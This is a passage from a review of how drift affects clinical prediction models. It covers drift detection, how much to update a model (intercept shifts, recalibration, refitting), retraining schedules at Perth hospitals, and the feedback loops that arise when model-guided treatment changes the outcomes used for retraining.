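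The two-network method's average AUROC was 0.806, compared with 0.794 for a logistic regression that updated continuously and 0.782 for the best locked model. This advantage was small and inconsistent. After the first detected drift, the updating logistic regression scored 0.819 and the two-network method 0.784. After the third, the two-network method led with 0.794, and its closest competitor scored 0.756. It is also unclear whether these scores are AUROCs, because the formula Avci and Pozzi give for the area under the curve is the one for Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one).

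Hemoglobin levels were similar in infected and uninfected patients in one period and different in the next. Avci and Pozzi suggest that new variants of the virus may be the reason, but a change in which patients the hospital tested could have had the same effect. The study covers one hospital in the first months of a pandemic, and laboratories can usually report its outcome quickly. Most clinical outcomes take longer, and the researchers acknowledge that their method depends on prompt labels.

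A group of clinics raises a further question, because a window that suits one of them may not suit the others. Dorn, Vishovan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Drift*, gave each clinic its own window while all of them trained a shared model. In their theory, the best length for a clinic is proportional to

σ × √( w / (λγ) ),

where σ is the noise in the clinic's data, w its weight in the shared model, λ the rate at which its patients arrive and γ the speed of its drift. If two clinics differ only in that one drifts 100 times as fast, its window should be a tenth as long. If they differ only in that one sees a quarter as many patients, its window should cover twice as much time, though it will still hold half as many patients.

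The researchers simulated 12 clinics in six specialties. Their model predicted whether a patient would have an emergency or inpatient visit within 90 days. The patients were synthetic, but the drift followed real surveillance data on influenza and COVID-19. When all clinics had to share one window, keeping the full history worked best. Separate windows reduced the gap between the model's average loss and the lowest possible loss by a further 33%.

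The gain was smaller, at 16%, with the training algorithm that Dorn and colleagues designed for this setting. A simpler rule, which uses a common window and extends it where necessary to give every clinic a minimum amount of data, came within 1% of the separate windows. Much of the practical benefit may therefore come from making sure that small clinics have enough patients. The researchers calculated each clinic's drift and noise from the simulation, whereas a real hospital would have to estimate them. They propose running several sets of windows in parallel and favoring those that do best on held-out records, but this leaves only half the records for training.

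### Difficulties with hospital records

ADWIN needs outcomes, so it is subject to label delay. The order in which outcomes arrive can also distort its results. Suppose a hospital predicts death within 90 days for 1,000 patients a month, and 3% of them die, most within a few days. The hospital records a death at once but confirms a survival only after 90 days. If the number of patients doubles the next month, the hospital records about 60 deaths that month but only 970 survivals, which come from the 1,000 patients of three months earlier. The apparent death rate is 5.8%, although no patient's risk has changed. The hospital can avoid this by waiting 90 days for every patient and entering the results in the order of the predictions, but then the newest record in the window is always three months old.

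Delayed outcomes also limit how a model can be repaired. *Online Probability Recalibration for Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, a thesis on predicting deaths in American intensive care units, studies how to recalibrate a fixed model when outcomes arrive late and only a limited set of recent ones is available.

When drift is seasonal, ADWIN can discard records shortly before they become relevant again. Suppose a model's error rate rises from 10% to 15% every winter. After nine stable months of 1,000 patients each, ADWIN would need about 2,000 winter patients to detect the rise, so it would discard the older records two months into the season. A model trained on the remaining window would then have to relearn spring patterns from new patients. Avci and Pozzi suggest separate models for summer and winter as one solution. In simulations by Dorn and colleagues, using the full history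 worked best for pediatrics and primary care clinics, where the drift was seasonal, even though the theory recommended forgetting older data.

ADWIN can miss a change that affects only a small group of patients, and the training data may include too few of them to learn from. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a hospital's patients, and the model's error rate for that group rises from 10% to 30%. The overall rate rises by only one point, to 11%. Even with the variance-based bound, ADWIN would need about 76,000 patients on each side to detect that. A separate ADWIN for the group would need only about 375 of its members on each side, or about 7,500 of the hospital's patients on each side. But monitoring many groups separately would also cause more false alarms. A 2,000-patient training window would contain only 100 members of this group. At a death rate of 3%, three of them would have died, too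 few for a model to learn what distinguishes those who die from those who survive.

How often patients have encounters affects every window that counts them. At 1,000 encounters a month, a window of 2,000 covers two months. If the hospital adds telephone follow-ups and the total rises to 4,000 a month, the same window covers two weeks, and patients with frequent calls fill more of it. A change in visit frequency can also change the average error. Suppose stable patients make 800 visits a month, with an error rate of 5%, and sicker patients make 200, with an error rate of 30%. The overall rate is 10%. If the stable patients start coming twice as often, the overall rate falls to 7.8%, although the model is no more accurate for either group. ADWIN responds to falls as well as rises, so with enough visits it would discard the older records.

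A window of fixed duration holds fewer patients when visits drop, as they did at Southampton in March 2020. Counting each patient once per month would keep frequent visitors from dominating the window. The hospital would still need to record when its visit schedule changed, because an alarm on that date may reflect the new schedule rather than a change in patients' risks.

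## Does retraining restore performance?

When a monitor raises an alarm and supplies recent records, the hospital still has to decide how much of the model to change. Retraining usually recovers part of the performance lost to drift. But a much smaller update often works as well, and retraining on too few patients can make the model worse than leaving it unchanged.

### From a new intercept to a new model

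The smallest update changes only the intercept, the constant that a logistic model adds to every patient's log-odds. In the recalibration formula, this means changing a while keeping b fixed at 1. This update fully corrects for a shift in prevalence alone.

A hospital can estimate this one number from few records. Its standard error is roughly 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n patients and an event rate of p. With 1,000 patients a month and a rate of 12%, the standard error after one month is about 0.1, which would usually place the new rate between 10% and 14%. For an outcome that affects 2% of patients, the same precision takes more than five months. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* adds that the unchanged ranking makes the new version easier to explain to its users.

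The next update also changes the slope, b, which rescales the predicted risks. It can correct predictions that have become too extreme, like those of Kopanitsa's deterioration model, but it can't correct a poor ranking of patients by risk.

Refitting estimates every coefficient again. Only this kind of update can correct the weight of a single input, such as a drug combination that doctors have begun to prescribe more widely. But it requires enough new data to estimate all the coefficients, including those that had not changed.

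Some updates fall between rescaling and refitting. For a random forest, Zhang (2022) mentions changing the weights of the leaves (the end points of each tree). Bayesian updating starts from the old coefficients and changes each one only as much as the new data support. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found in simulations that Bayesian updating did best when there were new predictors and little data. On real records, where the setting was changing fast and the outcome was rare, no method outperformed the others.

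The largest update is to replace the model, perhaps with one that uses new inputs. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* argues against starting from scratch, because that discards old data and earlier research. Its example is QRISK, whose developers now update the model every year and added predictors when they moved from QRISK2 to QRISK3. Some problems don't require a model update. When a laboratory code has become disconnected from its input, as at the Mayo Clinic, the remedy is to reconnect it.

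### Choosing the smallest adequate update

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a sequence of tests for choosing among these updates. The first test checks whether a model refitted on the new records fits them significantly better than the original, which is kept if it doesn't. Otherwise, the next tests compare the refitted model with an intercept shift, then with a change of intercept and slope. The procedure stops at the first of these simpler versions that fits about as well. Because the order is fixed, the chance of an unnecessary update stays near 5%, though it is slightly higher in small samples.

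One example is a model that estimates whether a man's prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm). Its developers used 409 clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men from a screening program in Rotterdam, 49% had indolent cancer. The setting changed here rather than the date, but the problem is the same. Refitting the model improved the fit by 326 on the chi-square scale, and changing the intercept accounted for all but 7.3 of that. Re-estimating the seven other coefficients would improve the fit by about 7 by chance alone, so the procedure selected the intercept change.

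The refitted prostate model would have been slightly worse than the model with only a new intercept. After a correction for overfitting, its AUROC was still 0.75, but its calibration slope was 0.86, compared with 1.01 for the intercept-only model. When the researchers refitted the model on just the first 100 men, the slope was 0.76.

A change in the event rate does not always require an update. In another example, 34% of patients with brain injuries died within six months, compared with 24% in the data used to develop the model. The intercept needed no correction because the inputs already accounted for the difference. The procedure still selected a refit, because some inputs had stronger effects than before. After the refit, AUROC rose from 0.84 to 0.85.

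The third example is the closest to drift over time. The model predicts serious bacterial infection in feverish children, and the new records came from the same Rotterdam hospital as the old ones. With 2,019 children, the evidence for refitting was strong (p = 0.001), but AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.77. A significance test becomes more sensitive as records accumulate, so a large hospital could refit its model for gains too small for any clinician to notice.

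Davis and colleagues developed a similar test that also works for machine learning models. In simulations, it generally recommended no update when nothing had changed, an intercept shift when the outcome rate had changed, and a refit when the link between inputs and outcome had changed. On records from veterans' hospitals, the test was conservative, and with little new data it sometimes recommended a simpler update than later results supported.

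*Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* summarizes how researchers then combined the test with monitoring for a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterization (threading a thin tube to the heart). Over six years, the system retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. The updated model was better calibrated than both the original, which overestimated risk, and a version retrained every year.

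### Refitting on too few patients

A full refit can perform badly, as it did for models that predict death within a year of a lung transplant. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* tested such models on American patients from 2007 to 2015. Mortality fell from 17.8% in the first three years to 13.2% afterwards, so there was drift to correct. Each quarter brought about 456 patients and 60 deaths, so a full refit had only about four deaths for each of the 15 parameters it estimated.

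Refitting the model every quarter on only the latest quarter's data gave an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.603 without updates. The calibration slope fell from 0.79 to 0.02, which means the refitted model's predicted risks were far too extreme. Shifting the intercept each quarter gave an AUROC of 0.605 and much better calibration. The small gain in AUROC comes from ranking patients from different quarters together, because an intercept shift cannot change the ranking within a quarter. None of the three versions ranked patients well.

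*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* reports that the procedure of Vergouwe and colleagues did not prevent the damage from refitting. When given one quarter of data at a time, the procedure kept the existing model in 12 of the 24 quarters but chose a refit in five, and the AUROC was 0.575. A bad refit stayed in use until the next update, which may explain why so few refits did so much harm. When given two quarters of data, the procedure never chose a refit, and the AUROC recovered to 0.601. Refitting every time on eight quarters of data gave 0.602. With more data, refitting no longer did harm, but it never did better than recalibration.

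The timing in this comparison is unrealistic. Outcomes for patients who received a transplant in the first quarter of 2010 were complete only in early 2011, but the researchers used them to update the model for the second quarter of 2010. In live use, every update would have come roughly a year later, and the benefits of frequent updating would probably have been smaller.

Recalibration seems to be a fairly safe default. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, the model ranked patients about equally well across periods and regions, but its calibration varied. Recalibrating it generally did no harm, even where it was unnecessary. With very few events, though, re-estimating even one or two parameters can add more error than it removes.

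### Six years in an emergency department

Emergency departments have far more patients to learn from. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) used all 589,310 visits to one hospital in suburban Perth, Western Australia, between 2016 and 2023. Its model predicts at triage whether a patient will be admitted, from inputs such as age, main complaint, urgency and the time since the last visit. The model uses XGBoost, which builds many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

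The model was trained on 133,814 visits from 2016 and 2017, then tested quarter by quarter on the 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. One version was never retrained. Two others were retrained on all the records available so far, one every quarter and the other every half-year. Nobody acted on the predictions, so they did not affect the outcomes used for retraining.

| Average, 2018–2023 | Locked | Half-yearly retraining | Quarterly retraining |
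|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| Daily bed error | 7.42 | 4.02 | 4.48 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.047 | 0.026 | 0.028 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the bed errors of the two retraining schedules. The figures here follow its results table.)

Bed error compares the sum of a day's predicted risks with the number of patients admitted. The hospital admitted about 62 patients a day, so the locked model's error was about 12% of daily admissions and the retrained models' errors were 6% to 7%. The locked model's AUROC declined in the later years, but its average was still higher than the 0.860 of the training period, so anyone who watched only the average would have seen no reason to retrain.

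These bed errors are smaller than a bed manager would see on a typical day. With about 208 visits a day, chance alone would make the predicted total wrong by about four beds even if every predicted risk were correct. The locked model's error was only 0.47 beds in its best quarter, so the measure must let overprediction on some days cancel underprediction on others, leaving the lasting bias in the predictions.

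An intercept shift is designed to correct that kind of bias. An error of 7.42 beds among 208 patients averages 3.6 percentage points per patient. If the bias persisted from one quarter to the next, a hospital could have removed much of it by changing only the intercept. Williams and colleagues did not test recalibration alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement in bed error required retraining. Recalibration barely affects how patients are ranked, so it is unlikely to explain the gain of about 0.02 in AUROC.

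Quarterly retraining had no advantage over half-yearly retraining. Both versions had learned from the same records in the first and third quarters of each year, and the quarterly version had newer records only in the second and fourth. After allowing for the difference in the shared quarters, Williams and colleagues estimated the effect of the extra retraining at 0.12 beds, well within the range of chance. This also implies that the half-yearly version was ahead by about half a bed even when both had the same training data, so its lead in the table probably comes from randomness in training.

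Even with retraining, bed errors rose over the six years in both retrained versions, although their AUROC gradually improved. The worst quarter was the first quarter of 2022, when Western Australia had its first major wave of COVID-19.

The training data may be part of the reason. Because the researchers never dropped old records, the newest quarter made up only about 3% of the training set by the end. The hospital admitted 32.5% of patients in 2023, up from an average of 29.8% over the previous seven years. If nothing in the patients' data explained the rise, a model calibrated to the old rate would have underestimated demand by almost six beds a day. Williams and colleagues suggest that large recent changes may have been underrepresented in the training data, and recommend testing other training windows.

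### How often to retrain

The same lead researchers compared more schedules at Perth Children's Hospital in *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). The study used 409,307 visits from July 2018 to June 2024, with the first year reserved for training. The model combined several types of algorithm and also used the triage nurses' notes. The table shows seven of the ten schedules.

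| Retraining | Mean AUROC | Mean bed error | Median bed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 | 2.14 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 | 2.15 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 | 2.48 |
| Every six months | 0.840 | 3.53 | 2.55 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 | 2.96 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 | 4.50 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 | 8.06 |

Retraining every three months was again no better than every six, but both were worse than monthly retraining. The earlier result may therefore mean only that both schedules were too slow for the changes that mattered, not that frequency is unimportant. The medians are closer together than the means, which suggests that slower schedules hurt performance a little in most weeks and a lot in a few.

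The paper defines bed error as the average absolute error per day. By this measure, chance alone would produce an error of about 3.7 beds, so the published figures probably average the signed errors over several days before taking the absolute value. The comparison between schedules is still valid.

Without retraining, the model's error in predicting the number of beds rose from 2.73 in 2019 to 10.6 in 2024, and its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799. With weekly retraining, the bed error fell from 2.47 to 1.78. So frequent retraining restored performance at this hospital, at least for the number of beds. But even the model retrained weekly did worse in quarters when the number of visits varied widely from day to day, and Williams and colleagues suggest adding inputs such as school holidays.

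Each round of retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so computing time is a minor obstacle compared with checking a new version every week. Admission labels also arrive unusually quickly, within hours or days, so label delay is barely a problem.

Retraining in response to an alarm could save some of this work, and in the Toronto replay it worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. Outside medicine, Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, found that selective updates to a loan model cut retraining-related costs by about 73% compared with retraining every year. That figure depends on their assumption that a retraining costs five times as much as a recalibration. A hospital would also have to decide how long to wait for new data after an alarm. Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai,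 in *When to Retrain after Drift*, propose a test that estimates how many post-change records are needed for stable retraining, though they designed it for general data streams rather than patients.

### Old records or recent ones

For rare outcomes, the number of cases can matter more than their age. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* tested models that predict suicide attempts, using the records of 412,943 mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Models trained only on the current year had an average AUROC of 0.763 on other patients from that year. Models trained on all years so far averaged 0.800, apparently because a single year had too few attempts to learn from.

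Adding recent records to the older ones improved performance. On patients from 2020, a model trained on all records up to 2019 had an AUROC of 0.888, compared with 0.824 for one trained on all records up to 2015.

A hospital can also estimate the many coefficients from its full history, then set the intercept, and perhaps the slope, from the last few months. The first Perth hospital could have estimated the weights for age and urgency from half a million visits, and the overall admission rate from the latest few thousand. Williams and colleagues propose something close to this, using recent records to tune the model before each new quarter. This approach would not help if the coefficients had changed sharply.

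Pooling the full history also assumes that the outcome label means the same thing throughout. A patient with an infection, a fever and a fast heart rate, without organ failure, has sepsis under the 1992 criteria but not under Sepsis-3, so a training set that mixes the two gives the model conflicting labels for identical inputs.

Researchers, including employees of a company that develops clinical machine learning, simulated this problem with 112,972 encounters at four hospitals. Retraining a tree-based sepsis model helped as long as the definition of sepsis stayed the same. At the end of the simulated pandemic period, the model's AUROC was 0.868 with retraining and 0.811 without. In a simulation that began in January 2021, the figures were 0.874 and 0.853. Dropping the oldest records made no notable difference. Retraining a neural network improved its calibration but sometimes worsened its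 ranking of patients by risk.

The researchers then labeled the records before 2021 by the 1992 criteria and the later ones by Sepsis-3. Each retraining round added 4,000 encounters with the new label to about 74,000 with the old one, so the new label still covered only about 30% of encounters after eight rounds. For most of the simulation, the retrained model ranked patients less accurately than the original model, which was never retrained. When the researchers relabeled the entire history by Sepsis-3 and retrained on that, the final AUROC was 0.877, compared with 0.852 for the original model.

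The simulated switch was artificially abrupt, and the labels only approximated Sepsis-3 because the data lacked a measure of consciousness. The company also has an interest in showing that such models can be maintained. But the warning does not depend much on the exact figures. Before retraining across a change of definition, a hospital should relabel the old records or leave them out. Relabeling is feasible if the hospital has kept the underlying measurements, but much harder when the label is a diagnosis code, because few ICD-9 codes have an exact ICD-10 counterpart.

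### Building a model that needs fewer updates

Developers can try to train a model that drift affects less, instead of repairing it after each drift. Domain generalization trains a model on several distinct sets of records, such as those from different years, to find patterns that hold in all of them. Domain adaptation adjusts a model to a particular new setting using some records from that setting.

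These methods have not reliably beaten ordinary training. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* tested a method resembling each of them on the Boston suicide data. On patients from the same year as the newest training data, Maximin, which guards against the worst case among the past years, had an average AUROC of 0.730. TransGLM, which borrows from past years that resemble the current one, had 0.794, and plain logistic regression on the pooled records had 0.800. Maximin lost only about 5% of its advantage over chance in eight years, but that advantage was smaller to begin with.

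Another approach is to pretrain a large neural network on unlabeled records and then adapt it to a specific prediction. *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift* studies this approach and cites Epic's sepsis model as motivation. That model was developed with data from 2013 to 2015. At Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019, it performed below expectations and produced many false alerts. The hospital had changed as well as the period, so this example doesn't isolate the effect of time.

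The suicide study's own method, ADAPT, tries to prepare a model for likely future changes. It works in three steps:

1. Fit a separate logistic regression to each past year. Split the current year's patients in half at random and fit another model to one half.
2. Form weighted averages of all these models' coefficients. Keep only the averages that predict the other half of the current patients well enough, and treat them as the plausible futures.
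3. Choose the model whose worst result across those futures is as good as possible, measured against the current year's model.

An approximation reduces the third step from a long search to one calculation. The result is the plausible future closest to the current year's model, measured by how much their predictions differ.

For example, a single coefficient might be 0.4 in one past year, 0.6 in another, and 1.2 in the first half of the current patients, while 0.5 fits the second half best. The cutoff for "well enough" is midway between the current model's error and that of the best mixture of past models. If errors grow with the square of the distance from 0.5, every value between 0.4 and about 1.0 passes, so ADAPT uses 1.0, the passing value closest to 1.2.

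Under the same rule, past models sometimes have no influence on the result. If the current year's model predicts the second half of the patients better than the best mixture of past models does, it passes the cutoff itself, and ADAPT returns it. The method uses past models only when current data are too scarce or noisy to do better alone. Much of its benefit may therefore come from reducing noise, which is valuable, rather than from anticipating future changes.

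ADAPT did better than the alternatives on the Boston patients. Its AUROC averaged 0.815 on the current year. Two years later it had lost 2.57% of the part of its AUROC above 0.5, compared with 5.14% for the pooled model, and after eight years the losses were 7.65% and 12.1%. At the average scores, the two-year losses are drops in AUROC of about 0.008 for ADAPT and 0.015 for the pooled model, so both declined slowly. The Boston models also transferred to patients at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, where ADAPT averaged 0.800 on patients from 2020 and the pooled model averaged 0.771.

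The method assumes that future coefficients will be close to a mixture of past and present ones. This suits changes that come and go, such as a bad influenza season, better than steady trends. In the example, every mixture lies between 0.4 and 1.2, so if the coefficient had been climbing every year, next year's value would lie outside that range. The long fall in deaths after heart surgery that made EuroSCORE inaccurate was a trend of this kind. The researchers say that something without precedent, such as a new pandemic, would need other measures.

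The mathematics also assumes that the mix of patients, P(x), stays the same. But most of the model's inputs are counts of diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and tests over the past year, which change whenever patients have more or less contact with the hospital.

To save computing time, the researchers kept every patient who attempted suicide but only 20 others for each of them, and they judged the models by AUROC alone. The results therefore show that ADAPT ranks patients well for longer, but not whether its risk estimates stay accurate. A hospital that used ADAPT with a fixed alert threshold would still have to check the model's calibration on its own patients and probably adjust the intercept from time to time.

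## What happens when a model learns from outcomes it has influenced?

In the Perth and Toronto studies, retraining helped models whose predictions nobody had acted on. In live use, predictions change which patients staff treat, treatment changes those patients' outcomes, and the outcomes become training data for the next version. The model may therefore cause some of the drift in a hospital's records.

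Machine learning researchers call this performative prediction, which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as a shift in the data in response to a model's deployment. The narrower form covered in *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), in which the outcome depends on both a patient's features and the prediction, is concept drift in the strict sense.

### When treatment hides the risk

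Suppose patients with certain readings have a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is 30% or more, and treatment halves the risk. A model fitted to records from before this policy puts these patients at 40%, so they get treatment and only 20% of them deteriorate. The hospital then retrains the model on the latest year's records. The new version puts similar patients at 20%, which is below the cutoff, so staff stop treating them and their risk returns to 40%. The next version estimates 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

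Each version of the model fits the year it was trained on but is wrong about the year in which staff use it. With 1,000 such patients a year, the hospital has 200 events in one year and 400 in the next. If the hospital had never retrained the model, it would have had 200 every year. Recalibration would do the same damage as retraining because it would also lower the estimate from 40% to 20%.

Keeping the old records does not solve the problem. If each year has the same number of patients, one year at 40% and one at 20% average 30%, so treatment continues. Another treated year lowers the average to 26.7%, and treatment stops. From then on, the estimate keeps crossing the cutoff, and these patients go untreated every other year.

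The amount of treatment may instead rise gradually with the predicted risk, s, so that the observed risk is 0.4(1 − s). If the first version predicts 40%, the risks that the hospital observes in successive years are

0.4 × (1 − 0.40) = 24%

0.4 × (1 − 0.24) = 30.4%

0.4 × (1 − 0.304) = 27.8%

and so on. They settle where s = 0.4(1 − s), at about 28.6%. The model now predicts its own effect, because a prediction of 28.6% leads to just enough treatment to leave a risk of 28.6%. It is perfectly calibrated, but the patients are worse off than under the first version, whose prediction of 40% led to more treatment and left them with a risk of 24%.

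Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. If a hospital keeps refitting a score without allowing for its influence, the scores either converge to a point where they predict their own effect or end up oscillating between two values. The proof assumes that the same mix of patients arrives in every period, that nothing else changes, that each version accurately fits the latest period, and that treatment responds smoothly to the score. The gradual example meets these conditions. The 30% cutoff fails the last one, because treatment jumps from nothing to full at a single point, but it leads to the same kind of oscillation.

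If higher scores always lead to larger reductions in risk, a high score leads to a low observed risk, so the next version of the model gives a low score and the one after that gives a high score again. The scores from every second version move in a single direction, and because a risk must lie between 0 and 1, they eventually settle. The odd and even versions may settle at the same value or at two different ones, which gives the two outcomes.

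Whether the scores settle or oscillate depends on how sharply treatment responds to them. In the earlier example of patients with an untreated risk of 40%, suppose the chance of treatment follows an S-shaped curve that reaches 50% at a predicted risk of 30%. The scores settle at 30% if the chance of treatment climbs from 10% to 90% over more than about 22 percentage points of predicted risk, and oscillate if it climbs more steeply. An alert with a single cutoff that staff follow closely is more like the steep case.

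The loop can also distort individual coefficients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of QRISK3. A high score may prompt a doctor to prescribe blood pressure drugs, which lower the patient's risk. A model refitted to these patients would then underestimate how dangerous high blood pressure is. Hospitals usually retrain when they suspect drift, so they may find it hard to tell this effect from a real change in their patients.

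### When a prediction confirms itself

The feedback has the opposite effect when a bad prognosis leads staff to withhold treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood. ECMO is expensive and risky, so the hospital in the example does not offer it to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%.

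In a hypothetical case described by Balcarcel and colleagues, a model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem cell transplant. The hospital therefore refuses ECMO to such patients from 2020 to 2025, and they die. It then retrains the model on these deaths, and the new version predicts a 0% chance of survival.

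The loop can occur even if survival does not fall to zero. The original 9% could be an average of 15% among patients who received ECMO and 3% among an equal number who did not. Under the new rule, survival would fall to 3%, and the retrained model would predict 3%. If better machines later raised survival with ECMO to 30%, the hospital would have no data showing the improvement with which to correct the model, because nobody in this group would receive the treatment. In the earlier example, by contrast, the true risk reappeared as soon as treatment stopped.

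A model's predictions can help bring about the outcomes they predict, even if nobody updates the model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital treats only the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most. Those patients die sooner than they would have with treatment, which makes the model's predictions look even more accurate than before.

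This example is also invented, but real prognostic scores can serve a similar purpose. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Whether withholding treatment helps or harms these patients depends on how much they would have gained from it, which a prediction of survival does not measure.

### Performance figures after release

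Both kinds of loop make the usual performance measures misleading. Suppose a model sorts 2,000 patients into a high-risk group and a low-risk group of 1,000 each. Before anyone uses the model, 400 patients in the high-risk group and 100 in the low-risk group die. The table compares these deaths with two possible results of using the model.

| Use of the model | High-risk deaths | Low-risk deaths | AUROC |
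|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Staff add a treatment that halves high-risk deaths | 200 | 100 | 0.60 |
| Staff withhold a treatment and high-risk deaths rise by half | 600 | 100 | 0.77 |

The model's AUROC falls when its use prevents 200 deaths and rises when its use causes 200. A hospital that judged the model by AUROC alone would therefore keep it only if it was causing deaths.

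Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens for a model with a single yes-or-no input, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. To interpret a change in AUROC, the hospital has to know which of those two policies it had and whether the model predicts a good or bad outcome. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised AUROC by more than 0.1, without extreme treatment effects. Real treatment policies are more varied, so the paper's rules for interpreting a change in AUROC may not apply in an actual ward.

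The calibration result is more surprising. If a model is well calibrated on old records and remains so once it guides treatment, then either treatment has not changed or it has changed only for patients whose outcomes the change does not affect. In the 40% example, a useful model should appear to overestimate risk after its release, because half of the predicted events no longer happen. The theorem assumes that nothing else changes, so drift in the opposite direction could hide this effect. It also applies only to models that guide treatment. A model that predicts admissions to help managers plan beds can be useful without changing any patient's outcome.

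A model's influence on outcomes creates a problem for automatic updating. Suppose a hospital monitors a deterioration model with an adaptive window, and the model's alerts start to prevent deaths. The prevented deaths count as errors because the model predicted them, so the window drops its older records, which may be the only ones the model did not influence. The hospital then retrains the model on outcomes that its alerts have changed.

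van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may shed new light on the disappointing test of Epic's sepsis model in Michigan. A low AUROC could partly reflect successful treatment, but it could equally mean that the model does not transfer well to new patients. Performance figures alone cannot separate the two.

### Simulations of intensive care

In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) used 130,000 intensive care admissions at Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to simulate what happens when hospitals act on predictions and then train models on the results. They varied how often clinicians followed the model and how well the resulting treatment worked. They set each model's threshold so that the model flagged 90% of patients with the outcome, and measured specificity, the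 share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

In the first scenario, the specificity of a model that predicts death fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. If these figures are percentage points, the retrained model would raise 90 to 390 more false alarms for every 1,000 patients who survive.

In the second scenario, the hospital was already using a model to predict acute kidney injury when it developed one to predict death. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower as a result. Staff who prevent kidney injury also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so the warning signs of kidney injury look less dangerous in the records than they are. A developer unaware of the kidney model would have no reason to suspect this.

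In the third scenario, the hospital used both models at once, and each reduced the effective accuracy of the other by 1% to 28%. Once staff have acted on a kidney warning, an earlier estimate of the risk of death is out of date, even if the models are locked. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, a summary of the study, explains that the hospital would need fresh data for each prediction, which can be costly or impractical to gather.

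The ranges are wide because the assumptions about clinicians and treatments differ. Vaid and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely know in advance how closely staff will follow a model or how much patients will benefit, and they conclude that no single method of updating works in every situation.

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated the feedback loop in which a model's predictions cause the outcomes they predict. The simulation used records of 31,269 intensive care patients in Boston, about 10% of whom died. If the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the clinician trusted it, the patient received palliative care and died, so the recorded outcome changed from survival to death. Wrong predictions of survival did not change the recorded outcome, because the simulation assumed that those patients would die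 despite treatment.

The model began with a false positive rate of 20%, meaning it predicted death for a fifth of survivors. The researchers reset its threshold after each update to keep that rate constant, but they had to use records that already listed some survivors as having died. When clinicians always trusted the model, its false positive rate on untouched test records kept rising, while the AUROC of a logistic regression stayed about the same.

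The loop also reversed the benefit of updating. A random forest updated every year did better than one locked after 1997 when the labels were correct, but worse when predictions could change the labels. Refitting on only the past year was among the worst strategies, although Nestor and colleagues had found it the best after the 2008 change of record software. A short training window quickly drops data from an obsolete record system, but it also drops the outcomes from before the model was in use.

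The damage was slower when the simulated clinicians trusted the model less. In one version of the simulation, they followed the model less as its false positive rate on the original training records rose. This helped with one type of model but not with a random forest, whose threshold had risen so much that its false positive rate on those records fell, so the clinicians trusted it more.

A second study, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), looked for ways to limit the problem. Simple models and standard methods against overfitting helped, because a large neural network can learn the false labels in more detail. Update frequency made little difference if the hospital kept all its old records. Frequent updates did more damage when the model trained on a sliding window of only recent records, though the clearest results came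 from data on people's incomes rather than patients.

The researchers also tried to find and remove the false labels. This is hard because the labels agree with the model's predictions, so they don't look like errors. On a set of credit records, none of the methods did better than chance. On the hospital records, the most effective remedy was to leave out every new patient whom the model had flagged. The model then depends on old records for high-risk patients, so it can't learn how their risks have changed.

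A silent trial, in which the model runs but staff do not see its predictions, can't reveal any of this because the predictions can't influence outcomes until staff start to use them.

### Evidence from hospitals

The assumptions in these simulations are severe. Of 1,000 patients in the first Adam study, about 100 would die and 900 would survive. If the model wrongly predicted death for 20% of those 900 and every such prediction came true, 180 more patients would die. Mortality would rise from 10% to 28%, and the hospital would surely notice. If only one in 20 of the wrong predictions came true, nine more patients would die, which would be much harder to detect. Adam and colleagues call their study a worst-case analysis. When the 2022 study made wrong predictions less likely to come true, the models deteriorated less.

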